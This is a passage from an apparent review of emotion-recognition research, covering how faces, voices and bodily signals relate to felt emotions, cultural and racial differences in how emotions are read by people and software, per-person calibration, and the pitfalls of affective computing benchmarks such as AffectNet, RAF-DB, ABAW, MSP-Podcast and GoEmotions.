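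The textbook chapter *Measuring and Manipulating Emotions* describes an exception to this pattern, a study by George Bonanno and Keltner in which participants' faces matched their reported feelings for sadness and anger but not for positive emotions. Sad expressions appeared when people talked about loss. Angry expressions appeared when they talked about injustice, but so did Duchenne smiles and laughter. Participants were describing their own experiences, which may explain why negative feelings showed more than they do when someone watches a film clip or loses a game. This explanation would also fit El-Tawil and colleagues' finding that models predicted speakers' feelings best when the subject mattered to them. If so, faces may reveal more about a user in real distress than about one irritated by a bug.

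### One set of numbers, two conclusions

Barrett and colleagues wrote their review for people who want to use emotion research, such as technology companies and courts. They judged the evidence mainly by reliability and specificity. Reliability is how often people make the predicted face when they feel the emotion, and specificity is how rarely they make it when they don't. If a system detected scowls perfectly and labeled every scowl as anger, reliability would determine its recall and specificity would determine its false-positive rate.

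Barrett and colleagues counted rates of 70 to 90 percent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 percent as moderate, 20 to 39 percent as weak, and anything lower as no support. They applied a similar scale to correlations, with 0.20 to 0.39 counted as weak. The cut-offs come from studies of how well people recognise expressions, and Barrett and colleagues only presumed that they also suit studies of how people produce expressions.

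By this standard, the evidence that people spontaneously make the predicted faces was weak. The review drew on an early meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols covering 76 studies and 4,487 participants. The predicted face appeared in an average of 22 percent of emotional events, ranging from 11 to 35 percent across emotions. The correlation between emotion and predicted face averaged 0.31, ranging from 0.06 to 0.45. A smaller version of the analysis had found that people made the predicted face more often than chance for every emotion except fear. Specificity was largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often people make the face without having the emotion.

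People make the predicted faces much more reliably when researchers ask them to pose. In two studies with students from several countries, the poses for anger, fear and surprise matched the predictions with moderate to strong reliability. The match was weak to moderate for happiness and weak for disgust and sadness. So people share a belief about what an angry face looks like and can pose it when asked, but they seldom make that face when they are angry. A detector trained on posed photographs would learn what people believe each emotion looks like.

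Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) later published three meta-analyses in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* The first included only studies that used FACS to look for the full expression, and the average co-occurrence of emotion and face was 0.13. The second also accepted partial expressions and other coding systems, which raised the average to 0.23. The third measured the correlation between the reported strength of an emotion and the strength of the predicted expression, which averaged 0.30. Across the analyses, the link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal."

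Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same analyses. They pointed out that the association is strong by the standards of their field. It is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 percent of the meta-analytic effects reported in personality and social psychology.

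Much of the disagreement is about which standard to judge the link by. Witkower and colleagues compare it with other findings in psychology, where most correlations are modest because many things influence what people do. Durán and Fernández-Dols compare it with what they take the theory to promise, a signal that regularly accompanies the emotion. The 0.30 figure is large by the first standard but disappointing by the second, and the 0.13 figure is even more disappointing by the second.

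The two sides also seem to rely on different figures. If 0.30 is 1.5 times the average effect, the average is about 0.20, a plausible size for a correlation in social psychology. The 0.13 is a different kind of quantity and shouldn't be ranked among correlations. Barrett and colleagues describe the co-occurrence figure in the earlier meta-analysis as the proportion of emotional events in which the face appeared, and 0.13 makes most sense as the same kind of proportion, about one episode in eight.

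Witkower and colleagues also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out within-person designs and kept studies of amusement out of their main analysis of happiness. They expect a fuller set of studies to show a still larger effect. The objection about within-person designs is a good one, since these are arguably the best test of coherence. But the high within-person correlations in Reisenzein and colleagues' review are mostly for amusement, so adding them would raise the figure for happiness and barely change the one for anger.

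### From the average to one person

Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are angry, and 13 percent of the angry users make the full expression. A system that recognized full expressions without error would find 13 of the 100 and miss the other 87. If it also counted partial expressions, which would bring the share to 23 percent, it would find 23. A system that looked only for the textbook scowl could therefore not match the 80 percent recall of the invented detector in the earlier table. The 13 and 23 percent are averages over six emotions, so the true figures for anger could be higher or lower.

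The reader would also raise false alarms, because some calm people scowl. Nobody has a good estimate of how many, so suppose that 10 percent of the 900 calm users show part of the expression while concentrating. Then 90 calm users and 23 angry users would scowl, and about one scowl in five would come from an angry person.

The link between anger and scowling in this example is real, and Witkower and colleagues are right in this sense. Angry users scowl more than twice as often as calm ones (23 percent against 10), so a researcher who compared 1,000 of each would expect about 230 scowls against 100, a clear difference. But the company has to judge from one scowl whether one person is angry, and most of the people it sees are calm.

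A similar calculation works for the correlation. Take two people at random and guess that the one with the stronger expression has the stronger emotion. If both measures follow a normal distribution with correlation $r$, the guess is right with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

With $r$ = 0.30 this comes to about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. With $r$ = 0.65, typical of the within-person figures for amusement, it is about 73 percent, though that figure compares two moments in one person's day. This suggests that software would do better to compare a user's face with how it usually looks than with other people's faces, if it has enough recordings of that user.

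These numbers limit what software can learn from the predicted faces, but faces might reveal feelings in other ways. Barrett and colleagues allow that people may express anger in other ways that are reliable and predictable, and a machine-learning system can pick up patterns that no theorist has listed. Namba and colleagues argue for studying single movements instead of whole expressions, and found that individual movements were associated with particular reported feelings. The inner brow raise, for instance, might accompany a judgement that something is new. Their evidence comes from 29 students and four types of film, so it justifies looking for such patterns but doesn't show that they would work on strangers.

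### Voice and bodily signals

Much of the research on voices tests how well listeners recognise emotions that actors perform, which is a test of perceived emotion. El-Tawil and colleagues' comparison of listeners with speakers is closer to a coherence test, and it found that listeners and speakers agreed far less about natural monologues than about acted conversations. One collection of monologues can't show how revealing voices are in general, but this one gives no sign that they reveal more than faces do.

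Few people can control their heart rate or how much they sweat, and a sensor can measure both without a human judge. But the most comprehensive meta-analysis that Barrett and colleagues cite, by Erika Siegel and others in 2018, found no consistent pattern of bodily changes for any emotion category. In anger, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same, and it can also rise in other emotions. Single studies often report a pattern that separates anger from fear or sadness, but other studies find different patterns, even with the same methods and similar participants. Brain imaging has had the same problem.

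Barrett and colleagues leave open whether today's measures are too crude to find a pattern that does exist. The research also has a circularity that better sensors wouldn't remove. To look for the bodily signature of anger, researchers must first decide which participants are angry, usually by asking them or by assuming that an insult had its intended effect. A wristband may still show that the programmer is worked up, but not whether they are furious at the assistant, anxious about the deadline or excited because the tests have passed.

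## Differences between cultures, groups and individuals

A link between anger and scowling is useful to a company only if it holds for the company's own users. A detector trained mostly on Americans may give wrong results for a programmer in Osaka whose face shows less emotion, one in Atlanta whose dialect it misclassifies, or one in Boston who always looks angry.

Most of the research concerns culture, and most of that tests the universality thesis, the claim that people everywhere recognise certain emotions from certain faces. Researchers usually test it by showing photographs to observers, so the results are about perceived emotion, which most detectors also learn to predict.

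### Matching faces to words

In the usual test of emotion recognition, a participant sees a posed face and picks an emotion from a short list, or hears an emotion word and picks a face. Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined 97 studies of this kind, covering faces, voices and other signals, in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002). Participants recognised the emotions of people from other cultures more often than they would have by guessing.

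Most of those participants had seen Western films or photographs, so stricter tests involve people who have seen few. Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues, in *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies* (2016), worked with children and adolescents in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. The two fieldworkers, who had learned the local language, laid out six photographs and asked each participant to touch the happy face, the angry face, and so on. Crivelli, Russell and colleagues, in *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (2016), gave a similar task to other Trobriand adolescents, who could also answer that no face fitted. The table gives the share of choices that matched the prediction.

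| Emotion word and predicted face | Spain | Trobriand Islands, first study | Trobriand Islands, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness: smile | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Sadness: pout | 98% | 46% | 53% |
| Fear: gasp | 93% | 31% | 39% |
| Disgust: scrunched nose | 83% | 25% | 22% |
| Anger: scowl | 91% | 7% | 6% |

Children on Matemo Island in Mozambique matched smiles to happiness on 56 percent of trials and the other faces on 22 to 53 percent.

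In the second Trobriand study, 56 percent of participants chose the gasping face for anger. The team then asked 58 Trobrianders and 58 Spaniards which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Most Trobrianders (78 percent) chose the gasping face, while the Spaniards most often chose the scowl (47 percent).

Defenders of universality have replied to these findings. In Suttie (2017), the psychologist Disa Sauter questioned whether Crivelli's results are consistent with each other. The table partly supports her, since agreement on smiles went from 58 to 100 percent between the two studies. In the first study, children also chose the gasping face about equally often for anger, fear and disgust. The result for scowls did repeat, although the numbers are small (about 2 of 30 choices and 2 of 36). Jessica Tracy pointed to the many studies that agree with the original ones, and to her finding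 that people blind from birth can display pride. That finding is good evidence that people don't need to see an expression to make it, but it doesn't show that others everywhere would read the expression the same way.

### Why a list of words raises agreement

A participant can beat chance on these tasks without recognising the emotion. Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues give the example of a list with the words happy, surprised, afraid, angry, disgusted and sad. Someone who sees only that a face looks unpleasant and agitated can rule out three of the words and guess among the other three. They will be right a third of the time, twice the chance rate of one in six. The Trobriand answers fit this account, because two dimensions that the team interpreted as valence and arousal explained nearly all of their pattern.

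The set of faces offered also affects agreement. Earlier studies in indigenous societies found a median of 88 percent agreement on smiles, but they didn't include a neutral face among the choices. The first Trobriand study did, and 23 percent of choices for "happy" went to it, which may explain much of the lower agreement in that study.

*Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (Gendron, Roberson and colleagues, 2014) directly tested the effect of supplying emotion words. In the study, 54 Himba people from remote villages in Namibia and 67 visitors at a Boston museum sorted 36 photographs of posed faces into piles by feeling. Half sorted freely, while the other half repeatedly heard a list of five emotion words plus "neutral".

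When they sorted freely, the Americans made separate groups for smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces but mixed pouts with wrinkled noses. When given the words, they separated all six types. In both conditions, the Himba grouped smiling faces together and wide-eyed faces together but did not separate scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. When asked what was in a pile, the Himba tended to name actions, such as laughing or looking at something, whereas the Americans named emotions.

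The team also computed a consistency score, the share of faces placed in a pile dominated by their own type. It was 67 percent for the Americans and 50 percent for the Himba. Across both groups, adding the words raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. So this experiment supports the claim that the two cultures sort faces differently more strongly than the claim that words create the categories.

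Word lists affect detectors too. Annotators often label training data by choosing from a fixed list of words, and many detectors have to output a word from the same list. When annotators agree that a face is "angry", they may agree only that it looks unpleasant and agitated, and that "angry" was the closest word on the list.

### The in-group advantage

Elfenbein and Ambady also found that people recognise emotions more accurately when the person expressing them belongs to their own national, ethnic or regional group. This in-group advantage averaged about 9 percent and was smaller between groups with more contact. Members of majority groups judged minorities' emotions less accurately than minorities judged theirs. In *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, a meta-analysis of 37 studies of voices, Laukka and Elfenbein found that people recognised emotions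 across cultures at above-chance rates, but more accurately within their own group.

Matsumoto (2002), in *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage*, objected that most of the studies couldn't show an in-group advantage. Suppose Dutch viewers read Dutch faces better than Chinese viewers do. Sharing a culture might help them, or they might be better at reading faces in general. To tell which, both groups have to judge both Dutch and Chinese faces, and only 21 of the 97 studies had that design.

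Matsumoto also required the two sets of faces to show the same muscle movements at the same intensity. In his own studies with matched photographs, Americans generally did better than Japanese judges on both white and Japanese faces, so there was no in-group advantage. But the leading explanation of the advantage is that cultures have emotional "dialects", slightly different ways of making the same expression, and matching the muscle movements removes any such differences from the photographs. Matsumoto's method is a fair test of whether people from different cultures read identical expressions differently. For a detector, the unmatched comparison is more informative, because users' expressions aren't matched.

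Recent studies with unmatched faces disagree about the in-group advantage. *The impact of spontaneity and presentation mode on the ingroup advantage* (Fang and Ge, 2024) found one between Canadians and Chinese for moving expressions of anger and disgust, both posed and spontaneous. *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* (Cong, Yurdum and colleagues, 2025) was a larger test, with eight emotions, 762 Dutch viewers and 738 Chinese viewers. The researchers had predicted an in-group advantage but didn't find one for both groups. Dutch viewers did better than Chinese viewers on both sets of faces, and both groups found the Chinese faces easier.

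That study may still show a trace of the effect. On posed expressions, Dutch viewers led by about 5 percentage points for Dutch faces and 2 for Chinese ones. The team had also discarded clips whose emotion viewers from the same culture couldn't recognise above chance. This left fewer spontaneous Chinese clips than any other kind (147, against 207 spontaneous Dutch ones), and could have made the remaining Chinese clips unusually clear.

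An observer's culture seems to change accuracy by a few percentage points, and at most about ten, between countries in regular contact. For most companies, this is a smaller problem than the gap between what observers perceive and what people say they feel, which is wide even within one culture.

### Video labelled by machine

Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, studied everyday behaviour instead of answers to photographs. They used a neural network to label facial expressions in six million public videos from 144 countries (Google Research, *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, 2021). They then measured which expressions occurred in which settings, such as weddings and sporting competitions. These associations were 70 percent preserved across 12 world regions.

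In a university article by Anwar, Keltner said the result supports Darwin's theory that expressing emotion in the face is universal. Anwar described the finding as people sharing about 70 percent of their expressions, but that figure refers to associations between expressions and settings.

The study's obvious weakness is its labels. According to ZME Science, the network learned from English speakers in India, who tagged facial movements with English emotion words. It therefore applied one group's interpretations to every country. The study shows that the movements these raters would call joyful occur in similar situations around the world, which is a substantial finding about behaviour. It can't show that the people in the videos felt joy, because nobody asked them what they felt. Someone who shares Fridlund's view that faces are social signals could accept this result, since weddings everywhere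 give people a reason to signal goodwill.

### Expression intensity in the United States and Japan

Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, added the missing self-reports. Participants, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan, watched short videos in front of a webcam, chose which of 34 emotions they felt, and rated the strength of each. The team collected 45,231 recordings. They trained a model on faces from one country to predict the average emotions viewers there reported for each video, then tested it on faces from another country.

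| Model trained on | Tested on | Correlation, raw | Correlation, rescaled by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Japan | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Japan | United States | 0.54 | 0.61 |

For comparison, models trained and tested in the same country reached 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. The American model was useless on Japanese faces until the team rescaled each measure of expression:

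$$z = \frac{x - \mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

Here $x$ is the raw strength of an expression, and $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are its average and standard deviation in that person's country. Suppose scowls average 30 points with a standard deviation of 10 in one country, and 15 points with a standard deviation of 5 in another. A detector that flags anything above 45 flags people in the first country who are more than 1.5 standard deviations above average. In the second, it flags only people more than 6 standard deviations above average, which is almost nobody. After rescaling, a score of 1.5 means 1.5 standard deviations above the country's average in both.

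According to these results, Americans and Japanese people mostly move their faces in similar ways for similar feelings, but with different intensity. Expressions of amusement, joy, disgust and romance were over 60 percent stronger in North America and Europe than in Japan. Rescaling for intensity made almost no difference among the Western countries.

This is the best evidence for shared meaning, but it has several limits. Only 61 participants were Japanese. The researchers told everyone to use their faces expressively, because people in a pilot had reported holding back. Programmers at work get no such instruction. The lead researcher works at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-inference software. Sadness and anger also fell on a single dimension of expression, so participants' faces didn't distinguish the two.

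The high correlations also describe averages over many viewers. From a single recording, the model predicted the average reaction to a video with a correlation of only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan, partly because people react differently to the same video. When the team predicted individuals' own reports, 70 percent of what the faces explained was particular to the person. This somewhat favours emotion inference, because a person's face carried information about their reaction that other people's faces did not. But the study could not establish how much of individuals' reports faces could explain in total.

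Self-reports may not be comparable across cultures either. English and Japanese speakers largely agreed on which videos were pleasant (a correlation of 0.74), but their arousal ratings were unrelated (−0.07). If a company asks users in two languages how worked up they feel, the two groups may understand the question differently.

### When software treats groups differently

Software can also give different labels to people who show the same expression. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Rhue wrote in The Conversation that, on average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous.

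Rhue then compared players who smiled equally. Face++ still scored Black players as angrier than white players at every degree of smiling. Microsoft's service scored them as angrier when the expression was ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smile widened. Nobody recorded what the players felt, so the study can't be used to calculate an error rate for either group. Still, it's hard to think of a reason why Black players would be angrier than white players who smiled equally in their team photographs.

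The results describe two products as they were in 2018, and there is little later evidence on faces. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) notes that Rhue used a small dataset with two racial categories, and that no later audit had compared more than two.

Text classifiers of the same period had a similar fault. Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The fault started with the annotators, who labeled fewer of these tweets offensive when told which dialect the writer was using. An anger detector would have the same problem if the people who labeled its training data misread a dialect. Elfenbein and Ambady found that majorities judge minorities less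 accurately, which suggests that this risk is common.

More recent language models may depend less on a particular group of annotators. In Li and colleagues' study of social media posts, language models did better than even the annotators who resembled the post's author. However, that result is an average over all authors, so the models could still do badly for some groups.

Suppose the invented anger detector, with 80 percent recall, has a false-positive rate of 20 percent instead of 10 for writers of one dialect. Among 1,000 of their messages, 100 of them angry, it would correctly label 80 as angry and wrongly label 180 as angry. Its precision would fall from 47 to 31 percent, and a filter based on it would discard 260 of these writers' ratings instead of 170.

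### What more data and calibration can fix

These findings involve three separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Problem | Example | More labelled data | Calibration to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different norms of display | Angry users in one country scowl less strongly | Helps if it covers that country | Helps |
| Different error rates | The software scores equal smiles differently by race | Helps if the labels are sound | Helps if the error is constant |
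| Different individual baselines | One user's resting face looks like another's scowl | Helps little | Helps |

Calibration uses the same formula as rescaling by country, but with the person's own average and standard deviation. A person's usual expression reflects the display norms they grew up with, so the company doesn't need to guess their nationality or ethnicity. Collecting more data from other people can't replace calibration, because that data doesn't show how a particular programmer looks when calm.

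More data helps correct unequal error rates only if the labels are right. More tweets labelled by people who misread a dialect would reinforce the classifier's mistake. The company needs labels from people who know the dialect or, for felt emotion, from the writers themselves.

Calibrating to a person by subtracting their average score removes most of the error if the software adds roughly the same amount of anger to every photograph of them, as Face++ seemed to in Rhue's study. It would not remove an error that depends on the expression, as the error in Microsoft's service did. The software would still overstate contempt in a Black user's ambiguous face but not in the same user's broad smile.

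Rescaling can't correct a difference in meaning either. If a gasp signals a threat in one place and fear in another, the software needs local labels, however well it measures the gasp. Rescaling also can't correct for an autistic rater whose expressions of frustration differ in kind from those in the training data. For someone whose face barely moves, as can happen with Parkinson's disease, rescaling enlarges the software's measurement errors along with the small real movements.

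Calibration also requires enough recordings of each person in a mix of moods. A company could collect these from a paid rater over several weeks, but not from someone who tries a chatbot once. Calibration assumes that a person's average state is neutral. If a rater has been miserable since the first day, the software will treat misery as that rater's normal expression and flag only the days that are worse. Rescaling by country carries the same risk. If a product works badly in Japanese and its users in Japan really are angrier, subtracting the national average hides that difference.

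## Reading affective computing benchmarks

A company choosing an emotion detector to calibrate to its own raters usually has to rely on benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed collection of photographs, recordings or messages with emotion labels, on which researchers compare models. Scores vary widely between benchmarks. RAF-DB and AffectNet are both standard collections of faces with the same seven labels, but the best models give the expected label to 93 percent of the test photographs in RAF-DB and only 68 percent of those in AffectNet. AffectNet's faces may be harder to read, but much of the gap probably comes from how the two teams collected their labels.

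### How a benchmark is built

According to *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (2026), AffectNet's creators collected faces by searching Google, Bing and Yahoo for 1,250 emotion keywords in six languages, while RAF-DB's creators searched Flickr in English. A search for "angry face" returns pictures that somebody chose to describe that way, so both collections probably contain more stereotypical scowls than webcam footage from an office would. About 77 percent of the people in RAF-DB are white, and *Faces or Models?* (2026) notes that neither team balanced its collection by age.

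Some studies use AffectNet with eight labels, and others drop contempt, which is hard for models to classify, and use seven. In the results that Georgiou and colleagues collected, a model called POSTER++ scores 63.8 percent with contempt and 67.5 percent without it. A buyer who compared one vendor's eight-label score with another's seven-label score could see a gap of almost four points between equally good detectors.

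AffectNet and RAF-DB differ most in how many people labelled each image. Most AffectNet images were each labelled by one trained annotator. For RAF-DB, about 40 people labelled each image and the team reconciled their answers, which removes most individual errors. Most studies use only the 15,339 of RAF-DB's roughly 30,000 images that were assigned a single basic emotion, which leaves out faces that people read as a blend of two emotions.

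A model also learns the labelling habits of the people who annotated its training images. Georgiou and colleagues report that a model called S2D reached 92.2 percent accuracy on RAF-DB after training on RAF-DB, but 76.2 percent after training on AffectNet. Its accuracy on AffectNet fell from 66.4 to 47.6 percent when it was trained on RAF-DB instead. A company's own footage is also new to the model, so the lower figures are a better guide to the accuracy the company will get. Such figures are rare, since 184 of the 185 results in the review's main comparison come from models tested on the same collection they were trained on.

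### How the metric changes the score

Affective & Behavior Analysis in-the-Wild (ABAW) is a recurring competition in which teams label faces in everyday video. *From Affect to Complex Behavior* (Kollias, Tzirakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round. Seven experts had given each frame of 548 videos one of eight labels. Of the roughly 1.5 million frames in the published breakdown, 34 percent are "other", 31 percent neutral and only 2.4 percent angry. A program that labelled every frame "other" would therefore be right on 34 percent of them.

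The organisers therefore rank teams by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so anger counts as much as neutral. The program that always answers "other" scores 0.51 on that label and zero on the remaining seven, for a macro-F1 of 0.06. Random guessing gets about 0.10 on this mix of frames. The organisers' simple baseline scored 0.225 and the winning team 0.391.

Accuracy is usually higher than macro-F1 when some labels are rare. *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (Savchenko and Tsypliakova, 2026) reports 58.0 percent accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.474 for one system on the same videos. Some of that macro-F1 came from averaging the predictions for neighbouring frames, which raised it from 0.414 to 0.449 in one comparison. Averaging across frames makes sense for video, but it can't help a detector that is given a single photograph or message.

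It also matters whether teams had the labels for the videos they were scored on. ABAW teams receive the labels for a set of validation videos, which they can use to tune their systems, while the organisers keep the test labels secret. The winning entry, *A Two-Stage Dual-Modality Model for Facial Expression Recognition* (Sun and Gao, 2026), scored 0.537 on the validation videos and 0.391 on the test. Savchenko and Tsypliakova's team came second with 0.386 on the test, only 0.005 behind, compared with 0.063 behind on validation. Tuning may not fully explain the winners' drop in score. When Sun and Gao rotated which videos they held out, they still averaged 0.512, which suggests that the test videos were less like the labelled ones. Videos of a company's users may differ from the labelled ones even more.

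### Scores for speech, text and large models

The standard speech collection is MSP-Podcast, in which at least five listeners label each clip. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used this collection and drew 93 teams. A single system with a macro-F1 just above 0.40 beat more than 95 percent of the submissions. Scores have hardly changed since. In October 2026, *Audio System One Model* (2026) compared current systems on MSP-Podcast clips, and the best reached 0.400.

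For text, many researchers use GoEmotions, a collection of English Reddit comments that Dorottya Demszky and colleagues at Google published in 2020. Raters labeled each comment with one or more of 27 emotions, or "neutral". The team's model had a macro-F1 of 0.46 on these labels. The same kind of model scored 0.64 when the team merged the emotions into Ekman's six, and 0.69 when the only labels were positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. So 0.46 is too low an estimate for a company that only needs to know whether a message is negative, and 0.69 is too high for one that needs to tell anger from disappointment.

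Large general-purpose models can label facial expressions without special training. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called FERBench from 11,072 test images in four existing collections, including AffectNet and RAF-DB, and ran 20 such models on it. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled 61.6 percent of the images correctly.

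| Benchmark | Labels | Random guessing | Leading result | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet (photographs) | 7 | 14% | 68.4% accuracy (2025) | Two annotators agreed on 60.7% of images |
| RAF-DB (photographs) | 7 | 14% | 92.6% accuracy (2024, equalled in 2026) | No figure, but about 40 annotators per image |
| ABAW (video frames) | 8 | 0.10 | 0.391 macro-F1 (2026) | No figure |
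| MSP-Podcast (speech) | 8 | At most 0.125 | About 0.40 macro-F1 (2025 and 2026) | Fleiss' kappa 0.23 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 28, several allowed | No simple figure | 0.46 macro-F1 (2020 baseline) | Three or more raters shared a label on 31% of comments |
| FERBench (photographs, general models) | 7 or 8 | 12.5 to 14.3% | 61.6% accuracy (2025) | Depends on the source collection |

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. The GoEmotions score is the original baseline, so it doesn't show how well current models perform.

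The specialised models were still ahead in 2025. The best general model on AffectNet scored 50.5 percent, and the best on RAF-DB scored 78.7 percent. GPT-5 scored only 23 percent on FERBench, mostly because it answered "neutral" when an image was blurry. That score is hard to interpret, because a detector arguably shouldn't find an emotion in a blurry face, and because the team used the same prompt for every model and different wording might have changed the result.

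Averages can also hide a complete failure on one emotion. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) tests Emotion-LLaMA, a model adapted for emotion tasks, on video clips it had not trained on. The model was right on 59 percent of all clips but on none of those labelled as disgust. Its score averaged over the seven emotions was lower, at 46 percent.

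### Acted and spontaneous speech

*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models that accept audio on 35 collections of emotional speech. Actors or volunteers performed the emotions in 28 of them, and the other seven came from podcasts, television and similar sources. After extra training on each collection, Qwen2-Audio, one of the models, averaged a macro-F1 of 66.0 percent on the acted collections and 40.1 percent on the others. It scored 99.9 percent on EmoV-DB, in which four people read scripted sentences in five emotional styles, but stayed below 40 percent on MSP-Podcast.

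Performers usually make an emotion obvious, which explains part of the 26-point difference between the averages for acted and natural collections. The two kinds of collection also define the correct answer differently. In most acted collections, it is the emotion the performer intended. In natural ones, it is decided by a vote among listeners, who often disagree, so even a very good model will be marked wrong on some clips. The size of the collection matters too. Qwen2-Audio scored 11 percent on a small acted collection of 1,181 clips and 60 percent on a large collection from Mandarin talk shows. The 26-point difference therefore shouldn't be attributed solely to the change from acted to natural emotion.

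Real users' words can indicate their emotion, but performers in acted collections often read the same sentence in every emotion, so their words carry no information about the label. When Zhang, Chou and colleagues had Qwen2-Audio transcribe the speech before choosing an emotion, its score fell on 22 of the 28 acted collections and rose on six of the seven natural ones. A high score on acted speech shows that a model can recognize a deliberate tone of voice, but a programmer complaining aloud about a failed fix may speak in a flat voice and express anger only through words.

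When an acted collection had fewer than four speakers, the team split its clips at random, so the same voices appeared in both the training and test data. TESS, a popular collection, has two speakers. Prompt wording also mattered most on TESS, where it changed Qwen2-Audio's score by 49 points before any extra training.

### What a majority vote discards

If three of five listeners call a clip angry and two call it neutral, the benchmark label is "angry", and a model that answers "neutral" is marked wrong. If no label wins, the organisers exclude the clip. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (2025) notes that the Interspeech test left out all such clips. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) found no agreed label for 19.4 percent of MSP-Podcast at the time, and for 25 percent of the acted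 collection IEMOCAP. A company can't exclude its users' ambiguous speech in this way, so it should expect worse results than the published ones.

Majority-vote labels are less reliable than they look. If 60 percent of all possible listeners would call a clip angry and 40 percent would call it neutral, a panel of five will label it "angry" 68 percent of the time, and two separate panels will agree only 57 percent of the time. A model that always gave the most common answer would do as well as any model could, but it would still be marked wrong on about a third of such clips.

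This sets a ceiling on benchmark scores, but people often put it in the wrong place. Georgiou and colleagues point out that the best AffectNet accuracy, 68 percent, is of the same order as the 60.7 percent agreement between two annotators, and suggest that label noise may be what holds the models back. It would be a mistake to conclude that models have passed the human limit. When two annotators disagree, either of them may be the one who slipped, so each agrees with the typical answer more often than they agree with each other. If each annotator gives the typical answer with probability $q$, and otherwise picks one of the other seven labels at random, they agree with probability

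$$A = q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{7}$$

Setting $A$ to 0.607 gives a $q$ of about 0.77. A perfect predictor of the typical answer would therefore score about 77 percent on AffectNet, which would leave models about nine points to gain. The 77 percent is only a rough figure, because it assumes that every image is equally hard, which is certainly false, and because annotators who share a bias would agree more often without being right.

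Some researchers now keep raters' individual votes instead of reducing them to one label. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) trains on the share of GoEmotions raters' votes that each emotion received. A detector trained this way could report that 60 percent of readers would find "this is useless" angry. That figure shows disagreement that a single label hides, and it is more useful to a company that wants to weight ratings instead of dropping them.

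The percentages need a separate test, though. *Audio System One Model* scored them with the same logarithmic penalty that is used to train reward models. A program that gave the same answer for every clip, based only on how common each emotion is, had an average penalty of 1.863. Every general audio model used without special training did worse, at 2.097 or higher, while the paper's own trained system had 1.507. Zhang, Chou and colleagues conclude that the answers of models without special training do follow the spread of human votes, but they pooled the answers to five prompts and used different measures. This evidence suggests it is unwise to weight a rating by a general model's stated confidence.

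### Wrong labels in GoEmotions

Some labels are plainly wrong, which adds to the noise from disagreement between raters. In 2022 Surge AI rechecked 1,000 GoEmotions comments and judged about 30 percent of them mislabelled. One was "aggressively tells friend I love them", which was labelled as anger. Errors like this would train an anger detector to react to the word "aggressively". Google's raters were English speakers in India who saw each comment without the surrounding thread, and Surge blamed many of the errors on missing context and unfamiliar American slang. The 30 percent figure may be too high, because Surge sells labelled data and so had an interest in finding fault, and its own staff decided what counted as a mistake.

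Several teams have tried to find such errors with language models. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) puts a comment and its existing label among the examples in a prompt, then asks the model to label the same comment. The model only has to copy the label, so a different answer suggests that the label is unreasonable. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) examined datasets for other language tasks and found errors in 6 to 21 percent of labels. When a model was more than 95 percent confident that a label was wrong, it was right over two thirds of the time.

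Correcting the labels has helped little. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), a language model revised the labels on 31 suspicious training comments in GoEmotions, and the results improved slightly. Revising 10 in another collection made the results worse. These numbers are too small to show much about the effect of a thorough clean-up. If a language model did a thorough clean-up, the labels would also shift towards that model's own classifications, and similar models would then score well because they classify comments the same way.

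### The case for progress

Noisy benchmarks can make emotion detectors look worse than they are. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* found that correcting the labels raised language models' measured performance by up to 15 percent. If GoEmotions is mislabeled at a similar rate, some of the model answers scored as errors are correct.

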